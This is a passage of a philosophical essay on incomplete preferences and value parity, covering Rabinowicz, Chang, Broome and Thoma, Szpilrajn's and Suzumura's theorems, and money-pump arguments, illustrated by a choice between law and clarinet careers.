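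Since each ordering ranks all the options together, the orderings also restrict which preferences an agent may combine. You may prefer law at 25,000 to the clarinet, or the clarinet to law at 26,000, but not both, because by transitivity you would then prefer law at the lower salary. Gert's ranges could not represent this restriction.

With more salaries, the middle band from Raz's example appears again. Suppose each permissible ordering has its own point of indifference between 5,000 and 40,000 euros, with law above the clarinet at any higher salary and below it at any lower one. Law is then better than the clarinet above 40,000, worse below 5,000, and on a par with it in between. The two careers are not equally good at any salary, although each agent is indifferent between them at one. The band is wide because permissible agents are indifferent at different salaries, and no single agent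 has to be undecided.

At exactly 40,000, every permissible ordering ranks law above the clarinet except one, which ranks them equally. Rabinowicz would call law at least as good as the clarinet in this case, even though it is neither better nor equally good. He objects to a related model of Chang's because it would count this lopsided case as parity.

In the two-ordering example, it is not permissible to be indifferent between the clarinet and either law job. Rabinowicz considers a further condition, that if you may prefer either of two options, you may also be indifferent between them, but he isn't sure it always holds. David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to him that someone familiar with analytic and continental philosophy might reasonably prefer either but could hardly be indifferent. The reconciliation does not depend on this condition, since an agent's ordering can be complete with or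 without ties.

One weakness, which Rabinowicz admits, is that "better than" is transitive in his model only because every permissible preference ordering is. Many philosophers think that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", whereas the transitivity of rational preference is open to dispute. Anyone unconvinced by the money-pump argument for transitive preferences would therefore need another reason to accept what the model implies about value.

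### What becomes of incomparability?

If every permissible ordering must be complete, none has a gap, so no two options are incomparable by Rabinowicz's definition. His full model distinguishes fifteen value relations. A person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent or have a gap, and rationality may permit any combination of one or more of these attitudes. Without gaps, only seven combinations remain. Raz's claim that law and the clarinet are incomparable would then be false, but only because the model could not represent incomparability. Rabinowicz allows gaps in the orderings for this reason.

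He counts two options as incomparable only if rationality requires a gap in preference between them. He finds few clear cases. One is a person and a state of affairs, since it makes no sense to prefer one to the other or to be indifferent between them. Another candidate is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must decide which of her children to save, but he wonders whether rationality or morality forbids her to prefer one. If rationality permits a gap without requiring it, he calls the options only *weakly incomparable*.

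An agent with complete preferences can accept that law and the clarinet are weakly incomparable, because rationality permits it to close the gap in its preferences between them, even if others may leave theirs open. It cannot accept that they are strictly incomparable, because any complete ordering would then violate a requirement of rationality. At least one permissible ordering must also close all such gaps together, over everything the agent might have to choose between, and permission to close each gap separately is not enough to ensure this.

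If Gustafsson (2022) is right that rationality requires complete preferences, it seems to follow on Rabinowicz's definitions that nothing is incomparable in value. But Rabinowicz notes a general difficulty. We may have reason to prefer something because the preference itself is useful, and we have to set such reasons aside when we define value by the preferences we ought to have. Protection from a money pump looks like a reason of this kind. If it is, an agent may have good reason to complete its preferences even where the options are incomparable, and the claim about value does not follow.

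### Can you prefer what you know is not better?

Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, examines an objection that would undo the reconciliation. If preferring one option to another involves judging it better, then someone who knows that law and the clarinet are on a par also knows that preferring either one would involve a false judgement. A well-informed agent could not rationally have either preference, so parity could not consist in both being permissible.

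Rabinowicz raises much the same objection to Chang, who once modelled parity with a set of legitimate evaluations, some ranking one option higher and some the other. He asks how an evaluation can be legitimate if it is incorrect. His own model is meant to avoid this problem because its orderings represent preferences, which he takes to be dispositions to choose. He needs some such view anyway, since defining "better" in terms of preference would be circular if a preference were already a judgement about what is better.

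He has in mind a disposition to make a deliberate and reasoned choice. On his account, someone who sees reasons on both sides, cannot or will not balance them, and takes the law job only because she must take something still has a gap in her preferences. He also mentions that preference could instead be treated as an emotion, so that to prefer law is to find it more appealing.

In *Value relations: old wine in new barrels*, Rabinowicz concedes that the 2008 model is open to several objections, but believes that a different view of preference avoids them. On this view, you favour law to some degree and the clarinet to some degree, and you prefer whichever you favour more, rather than having a single attitude towards the pair. This makes it easier to see how a preference can differ from a value judgement, since you can love one friend more than another without believing that she deserves more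 love.

Rossi argues that Rabinowicz's replies fail, and proposes to define parity by opposite preferences that are permissible only in a relative sense. The objection still seems to have some force if preference requires a reasoned choice, because the agent must then be able to say what its reason was. But it can point to the merits of a legal career and the weight it gives them. It would need to judge that law is better only if it had to think that no other weights were permissible, and Gert's proposal starts by observing that we seldom think this about our own preferences. The objection has less force against the agent of decision theory, whose preferences are simply the ranking it chooses by.

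### Is parity more basic than permissible preference?

Chang does not think Gert has explained parity away. His method also defines "better", "worse" and "equally good" by permissible and impermissible choices, so if it eliminated parity, it would eliminate those relations too. She compares it with defining colours by wavelengths of light, which does not show that red is any less of a colour than blue.

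Chang also rejects the method. She argues that how two options compare is a separate question from how a rational person should respond to them, so any connection between the two needs an argument and can't be true by definition. If "better" means "must be chosen, or else one has made a mistake", then it is a contradiction to say that one may sometimes settle for less than the best. Chang has no sympathy with that view, known as *satisficing*, but doubts that a definition can refute it. Rabinowicz answers with the example of a hotel manager who gives a poor family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. He says the suite is better as accommodation but not as shelter, and the manager is thinking of shelter. This reply handles some examples of satisficing, but it doesn't answer Chang's general point that defenders of satisficing are at least not contradicting themselves.

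She further objects that Gert's definition of parity is too broad, because it is also no mistake to choose either of two incomparable options, even after one is improved. Rabinowicz's definition avoids this problem because, when options are incomparable in his sense, you have to choose one but are not permitted to prefer it.

One can also define parity without mentioning preferences. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson (2007) was dissatisfied with Chang's description of parity as a difference in value that has a size but no direction, like the distance between two cities. Carlson points out that one thing can have more goodness, length or weight than another, but no city has more "distance" than another city.

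His own definition of parity relies on the idea of being *almost better*. Option A is almost better than option B if A is not better than B, but either everything better than A is also better than B, or everything worse than B is also worse than A. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third option is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other. Suppose the only careers are the clarinet and law at various salaries, with the middle band described above. Law at 40,000 is better than law at 25,000. It is also almost better than the clarinet, because it isn't better than the clarinet but every law job that pays more is. Law at 25,000 and the clarinet are therefore on a par.

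If Chang or Carlson is right, parity is a fact about options that implies nothing about preferences without a principle connecting the two. Parity would then conflict with complete preferences only if anyone who knows that two options are on a par must neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. Gustafsson proposed something close to this. Rossi (2015) reports in *Value and Preference Relations* that Gustafsson argued that every value relation has a corresponding preference relation, and that Rabinowicz's analysis violates this symmetry. On Gustafsson's alternative, two things are on a par if and only if we are required to hold them in "preferential parity".

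Rossi finds Gustafsson's arguments unconvincing. The symmetry between value and preference also fits badly with Gustafsson's later case for completeness. If preferential parity is an attitude distinct from preference and indifference, an agent that has it violates completeness. Rationality then could not require both preferential parity and complete preferences, so anyone who accepts the symmetry and the completeness axiom must deny that any options are on a par. Someone more confident that some careers are on a par than that value and preference mirror each other should give up the symmetry.

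### Is it vague which career is better?

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), argues that we do not need parity. In his view, it is merely vague whether law at 25,000 is better than the clarinet, just as it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome relies on *supervaluation*, a theory on which a vague word has many admissible precise meanings, called *sharpenings*. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Each sharpening of "better career" is a complete, transitive ordering and sets an exact salary above which law is better than the clarinet. If these salaries range from 5,000 to 40,000, then law at 50,000 is definitely better than the clarinet, and law at 25,000 is better on some sharpenings and worse on others.

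We can read the two orderings in the table as permissible preferences or as sharpenings. If they are permissible preferences, it is false that law at 25,000 is better than the clarinet, and false that the clarinet is better. If they are sharpenings, neither claim is definitely true or definitely false, but it is definitely true that one of the two careers is better. On this second reading, the first premise of the small-improvement argument, that neither option is better, is false.

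*Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, shows that vagueness and parity differ little in structure. It supposes that creative genius combines music and art with vague weights, and stipulates that one artist is better than another only if he is determinately ahead on those weights. Mozart is then definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to Michelangelo, so vagueness in the weights becomes parity between the artists. The post presents this only as proof that Chang's premises are consistent, and suggests that the formal structure does not determine which account is correct.

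Broome once relied on the *collapsing principle* to exclude parity. According to this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. This would rule out any region of definite parity with vague edges, because at an edge one option would definitely not be better than the other, while it would be indefinite whether the other was better. Luke Elson persuaded him that the principle has exceptions. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and does not care about size beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France may be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better and must be definitely large. But by the same reasoning China is definitely better than France, so France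 must be definitely not large. Broome now treats the principle as some evidence for his view rather than a proof.

He gives more weight to *gradation*. As the salary rises through the middle band, law seems to improve gradually relative to the clarinet. Vagueness explains this, since law is better on more and more sharpenings. If the two careers are definitely neither better nor worse than each other throughout the band, a higher salary seems to make no difference to how they compare until the band ends. This is a fair objection to parity as a single relation without degrees, but Rabinowicz's model allows for gradation. Every permissible ordering that ranks law above the clarinet at a salary of 20,000 also does so at 30,000, and some others rank law above the clarinet at 30,000 but not at 20,000.

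Broome's main argument concerns choices made in sequence. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. Broome supposes that on the first day the student can travel fairly safely but chooses to stay. On the second day only a more dangerous route is open, and he leaves. He ends up with a worse version of an option he turned down, like the agent that goes from law at 25,000 to the clarinet and then to law at 24,000.

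If the options are definitely neither better nor worse than each other, Broome thinks the student may have done nothing wrong. Broome considers Rabinowicz's answer that the student's choices reveal circular preferences, which no permissible ordering contains. But the student may have changed his mind overnight, which is not irrational after thinking again. If the comparison is vague instead, the student definitely made at least one wrong choice, because on every sharpening either the safer journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey.

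The same holds in the law example. The first trade was wrong on any sharpening that sets the point of indifference below 25,000, and the second was wrong on any that sets it above 24,000. Every sharpening therefore makes at least one trade wrong, and one that sets the point at 24,500 makes both wrong. In general, though, there is no answer to which trade was the mistake, and Broome denies that an agent that has made the first trade must therefore refuse the second.

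His criticism of Rabinowicz matters less for an idealised agent, which does not change its mind between offers. Such an agent never makes both trades under either permissible ordering in the table, once that ordering is extended to include law at 24,000.

### Chang's reply to the vagueness account

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang develops her earlier contrast between borderline cases and hard comparisons. If we stipulate that a borderline bald man counts as bald, nothing remains to find out, but if a teacher stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, how the two paintings compare is still an open question. Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". She insists that it is not a feeling of regret or anxiety, because it remains even when the stakes are trivial and the teacher is perfectly confident.

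Defenders of vagueness might answer that questions of value are special and always stay open to debate. Chang replies that, if so, vagueness no longer explains anything, since making the words precise would not remove the difficulty. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the difficulty is merely one of language. But Chang explains the remaining difficulty by saying that the paintings are on a par, so it is false to call either one more beautiful. Someone who doubts that parity exists will want independent grounds for accepting this explanation.

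In her second argument, Chang accepts Broome's account of what vagueness implies and uses it to argue against him. She thinks a rational person may leave banking for interior design and later return to banking without the bonus she could have had. Hard cases allow us to change direction, even at a loss. In an imaginary "Easy World", where one option is always better or the two are equal, reason would settle every choice except those between equal options, where we might as well toss a coin. In our world, she argues, we can commit ourselves to one of two options on a par and so create a new reason to choose it, or we can drift into one without commitment. Committing to design today may also make it wrong to return to banking tomorrow.

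Readers who think losing the bonus shows a mistake will count this argument in Broome's favour. Chang seemed less tolerant of such losses in 2005, when she wrote that defenders of parity treat protection against them as part of valuing the options properly. Her later view is most persuasive for people whose lives and commitments change. An idealised agent with fixed preferences never changes direction, so it gains nothing from permission to lose 1,000 euros a year.

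Chang also questions whether we can line up careers as Broome needs, each slightly better than the one before. A small change may introduce a new kind of value, or spoil the combination and make the career worse. This objection limits how widely Broome's argument applies, though it doesn't seem to apply to law jobs that differ by 1,000 euros.

### Gaps and indeterminate preferences

Preferences, like values, can be vague. An agent with a gap in her preferences between law at 25,000 and the clarinet definitely ranks neither at least as high as the other. An agent with *indeterminate* preferences definitely ranks one at least as high as the other, but there is no fact about which. The two agents may describe themselves in the same words and hesitate over the same choices.

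The money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits gaps in preferences, but Gustafsson found that it still works if rationality requires complete preferences and permits them to be indeterminate. This may be because, under supervaluation, an agent with indeterminate preferences has a complete ranking on every sharpening, or way of making those preferences precise. So if the argument shows that every agent with complete but intransitive preferences is irrational, it applies to this agent whichever sharpening we use.

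Treating preferences as indeterminate rather than gappy also helps with the money pump. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent with gaps paid 1,000 euros a year to avoid a later choice it could not predict. If its preferences are instead indeterminate, the best outcome on every sharpening is either law at 25,000 or the clarinet with the short commute, and the agent can reach either one by refusing the first offer. Because law at 24,000 is not best on any sharpening, the agent definitely should not take it.

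So an agent can satisfy completeness and transitivity without having a definite point of indifference. This completeness is weaker than in the standard theory, and it gives the agent less guidance. When the agent holds law at 25,000 and someone offers it the clarinet, it is indeterminate whether the agent prefers to accept. The agent knows only that accepting and later taking law at 24,000 would include at least one mistake. It needs a single ordering to have a definite preference about the first trade.

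## How can an agent set a precise point of indifference?

*Precisification* turns preferences with gaps into a single complete and transitive ordering that keeps every strict preference the agent already had. In the law example, the agent has to choose a salary between 5,000 and 40,000 euros at which to be indifferent between the two careers. Mathematicians have worked out when such an ordering exists, but it is harder to say what could make one salary a better point of indifference than another.

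### When a complete ordering exists

Edward Szpilrajn proved the basic theorem in 1930. In the version that decision theorists use, any transitive preferences, however incomplete, have a complete and transitive *extension*. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) define an extension as preferences that keep every "at least as preferred as" comparison from the original and keep every strict preference strict. The agent may therefore add comparisons, but it may not reverse a strict preference or weaken it to indifference.

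The proof closes one gap at a time.

1. Take two options, X and Y, that the agent does not rank, and add X ≽ Y.
2. Restore transitivity. Whenever A ≽ X and Y ≽ B, add A ≽ B.
3. Check that every strict preference survives. If step 2 added A ≽ B when the agent already had B ≻ A, then the agent already had Y ≽ B, B ≽ A and A ≽ X. By transitivity it already had Y ≽ X, so there was no gap between X and Y to close.
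4. Repeat until no gaps remain.

With finitely many options, this process ends. With infinitely many, the proof needs the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to select one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets without giving a rule for the selection. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) therefore calls the theorem "not constructive", meaning that it establishes that an ordering exists without providing a way to find one.

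An agent's preferences don't have to be transitive to have a complete, transitive extension. Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that they have one if and only if they are Suzumura consistent, which means that no cycle of "at least as preferred as" contains a strict preference. Consistency is necessary because an extension must keep every existing preference, and no transitive ordering can keep a cycle such as A ≽ B, B ≽ C and C ≻ A. It is also sufficient. Adding every comparison that a chain of existing ones implies makes the preferences transitive, and it preserves every strict preference because consistency rules out any chain that implies the reverse. Szpilrajn's theorem then guarantees that the resulting preferences have a complete, transitive extension.

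In *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023) explain why Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity, suits an agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, they consider it reasonable to forbid the agent to prefer C to A, but they see nothing wrong with leaving A and C unranked. Once the agent ranks every pair, the two conditions are equivalent, because complete preferences that satisfy Suzumura consistency are always transitive.

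An agent with a gap in its preferences across the middle band can set a precise point of indifference just by adding preferences. An agent that calls itself indifferent across the whole band must first give up some of its indifferences, because its preferences violate Suzumura's condition.

Neither theorem determines a particular ordering. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives the corollary that if an agent with transitive preferences does not rank B at least as high as A, some complete, transitive extension of those preferences ranks A strictly above B. If the agent also does not rank A at least as high as B, another extension ranks B strictly above A. The agent can therefore fill any single gap of this kind by ranking either option above the other.

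### A point at 20,000 euros

The agent could close the gap between law and the clarinet by repeatedly narrowing it. Suppose it first puts law at 25,000 above the clarinet. By transitivity, every better-paid law job is now above the clarinet too, which closes the gap from 25,000 to 40,000 in one step. If it then puts the clarinet above law at 15,000, it closes the gap from 5,000 to 15,000. The agent continues in this way until it reaches 20,000, where it ranks the two careers level. The finished ordering is:

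- L(p) ≻ L(q) whenever p is greater than q.
- L(p) ≻ C whenever p is greater than 20,000.
- L(p) ~ C when p is exactly 20,000.
- C ≻ L(p) whenever p is less than 20,000.

We can show that these preferences are complete and transitive by giving each law job a score equal to its salary and the clarinet a score of 20,000. The agent prefers whichever option has the higher score, and the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive.

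| Law salary | Preference before | Preference after |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Clarinet | Clarinet |
| 19,999 | Gap | Clarinet |
| 20,000 | Gap | Indifferent |
| 20,001 | Gap | Law |
| 50,000 | Law | Law |

Szpilrajn's theorem does not require the tie at 20,000. The agent could instead put the clarinet above law at 20,000 but below law at every higher salary, even one that is higher by a fraction of a cent. That ordering is complete and transitive but has no point of indifference. To exclude it, the agent needs an ordering that is also *continuous*, which roughly means that a tiny change in an option does not make it jump in rank. Continuity requires further conditions, and *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem* describes a line of research on them. In the law example, the scores make the ordering continuous.

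The agent also has to score other versions of the clarinet career. A version with a grant of 1,000 euros a year must score above 20,000, and one with a long commute must score below 20,000. If the agent values a euro of the grant as much as a euro of law salary, the version with the grant scores 21,000. The score for the version with the commute depends on how much the agent minds commuting. Until it decides, it has neither a preference nor indifference between that version and law at, say, 19,500.

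### Adding a third career

With three careers, the agent cannot set its points of indifference independently. Suppose it could also teach, and let T(q) be a teaching job that pays q. Its existing preferences leave three ranges in which it could set these points.

| Comparison | What the agent has to set | Open range |
|---|---|---|
| Law and clarinet | The law salary level with the clarinet | 5,000 to 40,000 |
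| Teaching and clarinet | The teaching salary level with the clarinet | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| Law and teaching | The extra pay that makes law level with teaching | 0 to 10,000 |

For simplicity, suppose the extra pay is the same at every salary. If the agent sets the first point at 20,000 and the extra pay at 4,000, then C ~ L(20,000) and L(20,000) ~ T(16,000). By transitivity, C ~ T(16,000), so these two choices also set the teaching salary at 16,000. This is within the open range, and the three points are consistent.

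If the agent ignored this and set the teaching salary at 12,000, it would be indifferent between law at 20,000 and the clarinet, between the clarinet and teaching at 12,000, and between teaching at 12,000 and law at 16,000. It could make all three swaps without going against a preference and end up in law earning 4,000 euros a year less. Suzumura's condition forbids this kind of cycle.

Two indifference points can also be acceptable separately but not together. Suppose the agent sets the law salary at 38,000 and the extra pay at 2,000, both within their ranges. The agent would then have to be indifferent between the clarinet and teaching at 36,000. But the agent already prefers teaching to the clarinet whenever teaching pays more than 30,000, so this combination would replace a strict preference with indifference.

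Suppose an agent has transitive preferences and does not rank any two members of a set of options. By a result of Kenneth Arrow's, which Bossert and Suzumura call Arrow's lemma, the agent can put those options in any order and extend its preferences to a complete ordering that includes that order. Law at 20,000, teaching at 15,000 and the clarinet form such a set, so the agent could adopt any of their six strict orders. The lemma does not apply to law at 38,000, teaching at 36,000 and the clarinet, because the agent already ranks teaching at 36,000 against the clarinet.

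Adding more careers adds more restrictions. Ten careers make 45 pairs, but if each pair has a fixed difference in pay, the agent can set only nine points freely. Those nine determine the other 36, each of which must fall within its own range. The agent can more easily give each career one score, such as the salary at which they would be indifferent between that career and law, and then check the scores against their existing preferences.

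### What the theory leaves open

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is correct, and therefore that rational agents must have precise preferences. She argues that it may still be an open question which precise preferences an agent should adopt, because neither the theory nor the agent's own attitudes has to determine the answer.

Her main examples concern someone looking for a flat. Flat A is small and far from nature, but has a short commute and tasteful fixtures. Flat B costs the same and is large and close to nature, but has a long commute and tacky fixtures. The person cares about all these features but may have no view about how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth. If so, the person's attitudes don't determine whether she should prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent. Calling the person indifferent doesn't help,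 because if similar flats come in many sizes, the theory requires an exact size at which she begins to prefer one.

She could try counting advantages, but Thoma describes three flats for which that method fails.

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Flat D beats Flat C on size and commute, Flat E beats Flat D on size and nature, and Flat C beats Flat E on commute and nature. Someone who counts advantages will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. No complete, transitive ordering can include all three preferences, by Suzumura's theorem. She must drop at least one before she can make the rest precise, and her attitudes may not determine which.

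Vague desires cause a similar problem. Imagine a row of flats that differ only in their fixtures, from clearly tacky at one end to clearly tasteful at the other. Neighbouring flats differ by as little as one ornate golden door handle. Someone who wants a tasteful flat and makes no finer distinctions will be indifferent between any two neighbours, but will prefer the last flat to the first. To satisfy transitivity, she must somewhere prefer a flat to its neighbour, although her desire does not distinguish between them.

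Thoma sees two ways to understand this demand. The first is that the vague desire itself is the problem, and the person should replace it with a precise one, such as a desire for flats that meet some exact standard of taste. The second is that the desire can stay vague, and only the preferences she forms in order to choose have to be precise. In that case, the line she draws in the row is "an arbitrary pick".

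On the first reading, an agent choosing a career must decide how much music matters to it compared with money, and its point of indifference follows from that. On the second, its concerns for music and money can stay imprecise, and it uses the number 20,000 for choosing. Thoma thinks money-pump arguments fit the second reading particularly well, and this seems right. An agent that always acts on the same ordering avoids the losses whether or not it has changed what it cares about, so the threat of loss gives it no reason to change its desires too.

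Ranking the jobs does not settle every preference either. An agent with a point of indifference at 20,000 may have no view about whether it prefers the clarinet to an even chance of law at 10,000 or law at 30,000. Thoma makes the same point about attitudes to risk with the *Allais paradox*. Many people prefer a certain 250 million euros to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 250 million, a 10 per cent chance of 1.25 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 1.25 billion to an 11 per cent chance of 250 million. If they care only about money, this combination violates expected utility theory, because removing an 89 per cent chance of 250 million from both options in the first choice produces the second. They could restore consistency by taking more risk in the first choice or less in the second. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological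 fact about which change would better reflect their attitude to risk.

### Learning where the point is

Perhaps the agent already has a point of indifference and only needs to find it. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) models a person who starts with no preferences among a finite set of options and learns to rank one more pair at each stage. In an example with three options, the person learns to prefer x to y, then z to y, then x to z. Learning to rank three options takes three stages and can end in any of six orderings, while four options take six stages and can end in any of 24.

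Every stage in this model keeps all the preferences from earlier stages, much as each step does in the proof of Szpilrajn's theorem. That is a strong assumption about learning, since a person who tries law may find that she was wrong to prefer it to teaching. The model shows how someone could arrive at a complete ordering, but it doesn't establish that one of the six was correct all along.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who has preferences but is unsure what they are. She learns about them from how much she enjoys what she consumes, while a provider decides which goods or bundles to offer her. Some patterns of consumption reveal her preferences, but others sustain a mistaken belief or prevent learning altogether, so more experience does not always teach her more. Careers raise the same difficulty. Someone who has only ever played the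 clarinet among close friends may not know how much of her enjoyment came from the music.

An agent can also learn by reflecting. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and think that any division only moves value from one to the other. After reflecting, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits them both. A broadly described option often has better and worse versions, and an agent that learns to tell them apart can choose a better one. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts.

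London and Mohseni contrast their approach with that of the philosopher Isaac Levi. When an agent cannot reconcile its values, Levi considers every way of weighting them, keeps the options that do best on some weighting, and uses second-order values to choose among those. London and Mohseni think inquiry can change the values being weighed, so the agent may be able to remove a conflict without assigning weights. For example, an agent choosing between careers in law and music might find that it valued a musical career for the chance to perform in public, which a lawyer can do at weekends.

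However, their formal model starts from preferences that are complete over the most finely described possibilities. The agent starts with coarser descriptions and adds detail. They argue that the approach also works within Levi's framework, where the weights may stay unsettled, but they say only that refinement can sometimes dissolve a dilemma. Refinement could turn a choice between law and music into a choice between more fully described versions of each, and still leave the agent's preferences between those versions incomplete.

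Learning is therefore most useful when the gap comes from ignorance. Showing the agent what each life is like may narrow the range from 5,000–40,000 to 15,000–25,000, for example. But an idealised agent is not ignorant of its preferences, and Chang's coffee drinker has both cups in front of her and still finds neither better. If the careers are on a par, even an agent with complete information will not find a precise salary at which it is indifferent.

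### Committing to a career

Chang believes that a person in this position can create a reason. In *Hard Choices*, she distinguishes *given* reasons, which do not depend on the will, from *will-based* reasons, which a person creates by committing to something. In her example, the given reasons for choosing law and philosophy are on a par. A person can commit to the financial security of a legal career, and this security then counts as an additional reason to choose law. She may now have most reason, all things considered, to become a lawyer. Someone else with the same given reasons could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher.

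A commitment of this kind differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it. It also differs from a resolute choice because it need not depend on earlier choices and does not bind the person later. In Chang's example, you can commit to building a life with George, a casual fling, and undo the commitment a moment later if you have second thoughts. Given reasons also limit what the will can do, so no one can create an adequate reason for murder by committing to it.

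Chang argues that willing something to be a reason differs from believing, wanting or intending anything. It presupposes that one can succeed, as stipulating a word's meaning does. She finds it implausible that some independent principle could make our reasons depend on an activity that already presupposes the power to create them. She concludes that if commitments change our reasons, they must do so by being the source of new ones. A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that commitments change our reasons, because people can presuppose a power they lack. On the sceptic's view, the new lawyer has changed what she cares about or intends to do, and her other reasons are unchanged.

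Even if Chang is right, a commitment may not provide a point of indifference. The person commits to a feature of one option, such as financial security, rather than to an exchange rate between money and music. Unless her new reason has an exact strength, she may prefer law at 25,000 and still have a gap between the clarinet and law at 12,000. Chang allows that given and will-based reasons may together be on a par, and the person can then make a further commitment. Because she can undo a commitment at any moment, it also does not give her the fixed ordering that protects an agent from money pumps.

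### Picking a number

An agent can set a precise point of indifference by picking it arbitrarily, without discovering or creating a reason for that particular number. A country does something similar when it chooses which side of the road to drive on. It has good reason to have a rule and, once people are following it, good reason to keep it, even if the opposite rule would have been just as good. Likewise, the agent has a reason to set some point between 5,000 and 40,000 but no reason to set it at 20,000 instead of 21,000.

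Chang objects to settling hard cases by tossing a coin, but only when the coin is used to decide how the options compare, and the agent does not use its number for that. She also accepts that a person may rationally drift into one of two options on a par, for example by taking the safest career or the one their parents would like. Drifting does not go against the person's given reasons, and neither does acting on a point within the open range.

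The greater danger is that the agent will pick a point of indifference more than once. Thoma notes that when attitudes leave a preference open, the context may settle it. Someone may choose Flat A after an annoying commute and Flat B when the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature on the walls. Neither choice has to be a mistake, but an agent that changes its point between choices can lose money. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the clarinet and law at 30,000 euros a year. It would swap law at 25,000 for the clarinet. If its point then moved to 20,000, it would swap the clarinet for law at 24,000. It would have preferred each trade at the time, but together they would leave it 1,000 euros a year worse off.

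I think the best procedure for an idealised agent is to learn whatever there is to learn, then pick one of the remaining orderings and keep it. A commitment may give the agent's choice a meaning that an arbitrary number lacks, but the agent can be precise without a commitment.

### Are the careers still on a par?

An agent that has only picked a point can judge the careers as it did before. It knows it could have chosen 30,000 without making a mistake, so its preference for law at 25,000 gives it no reason to think law is better than the clarinet.

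The other methods may change the agent's judgement. If the agent refines its desires, and a good career for it is one that satisfies them, law at 25,000 may become better for it. If parity instead depends on the whole set of permissible orderings, as Rabinowicz proposed, one agent's refinement leaves the careers on a par. On Chang's view, a commitment leaves the given reasons on a par but can give the agent more reason overall to choose one career. If the agent learns that law at 25,000 was already the better career, the two were never on a par.

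The agent's preferences no longer contain anything like parity. It strictly prefers law at 25,000 euros a year to the clarinet. At 20,000 it prefers neither, but one more euro would make it prefer law. If it earned 25,000 in law, it would therefore accept a pay cut of almost 5,000 rather than switch to the clarinet, although it judges that the clarinet would be no worse. It chooses between the two careers just as an agent would if it believed that law becomes the better career at 20,000.

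An agent that sets a precise point of indifference has different choices open to it from an agent that keeps its gap and takes the law job anyway. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* illustrates this with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict which one it will reach. But it was free to walk either way, and its preferences are no more complete than before. Similarly, an agent with a gap may take law at 25,000 over the clarinet today and, in a fresh choice tomorrow, take the clarinet over law at 26,000. An agent with its point at 20,000 has to take law both times.

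## What freedom does the agent lose once the point is set?

Before the agent sets its point of indifference, it may take either career at any law salary from 5,000 to 40,000 euros. Once it sets the point at 20,000, it may take either only when law pays exactly 20,000. Both jobs are still on offer, but at every other salary the agent's own preferences now require it to take a particular one.

The loss grows when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose it chooses between law at 25,000 and the clarinet every year for ten years. With a gap in its preferences, it could follow any of 1,024 sequences of jobs. With its point at 20,000, it can follow only one, ten years of law. But an agent that is only offered law jobs paying more than 40,000 loses nothing, because it would have taken law anyway.

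### Why the point has to stay put

If the agent tries to recover its freedom by moving the point whenever it likes, it can lose money. Suppose its point is 20,000 euros today and 30,000 tomorrow, and that it values a euro equally in either career. Today it plays the clarinet, which it values as much as a law job paying 20,000, so it would pay up to 5,000 to get a law job paying 25,000. Tomorrow it will value the clarinet as much as a law job paying 30,000, so it would pay up to 5,000 to leave law again. After both trades it is playing the clarinet again and is up to 10,000 euros poorer.

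The salary affects only how the loss divides between the two days. If the point moves from a to b and the law job pays a salary p between a and b, the agent will pay up to p − a to enter law and up to b − p to leave. The total is b − a, the distance the point has moved. If the point then moves back to 20,000, the exploiter can start again.

An agent that knew its point was about to move could protect itself. It would see that taking the law job leads back to the clarinet with less money, and refuse. But it would then be turning down a job it prefers today only because it can't trust itself to stay. It might even pay for a contract that stopped it from leaving. So an agent whose point moves loses either money or a job it wants.

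An agent with a gap can change careers without changing its preferences. It need not pay for the law job, since it does not prefer law at 25,000 to the clarinet. If it takes the job, a protective rule like Thornley's lets it return to the clarinet for free but not for a fee, because the clarinet minus a fee is worse than the clarinet it gave up.

According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, it is well accepted in experimental psychology that people's preferences are unstable even over very short periods. Some of these changes depend systematically on how someone presents the options, so a trader who knows which presentation raises a person's point can exploit the changes more easily by timing offers to match. The idealised agent avoids this problem because its preferences are stable by definition, but that stability also means it can never reopen the choice.

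### Picking, changing one's mind and learning

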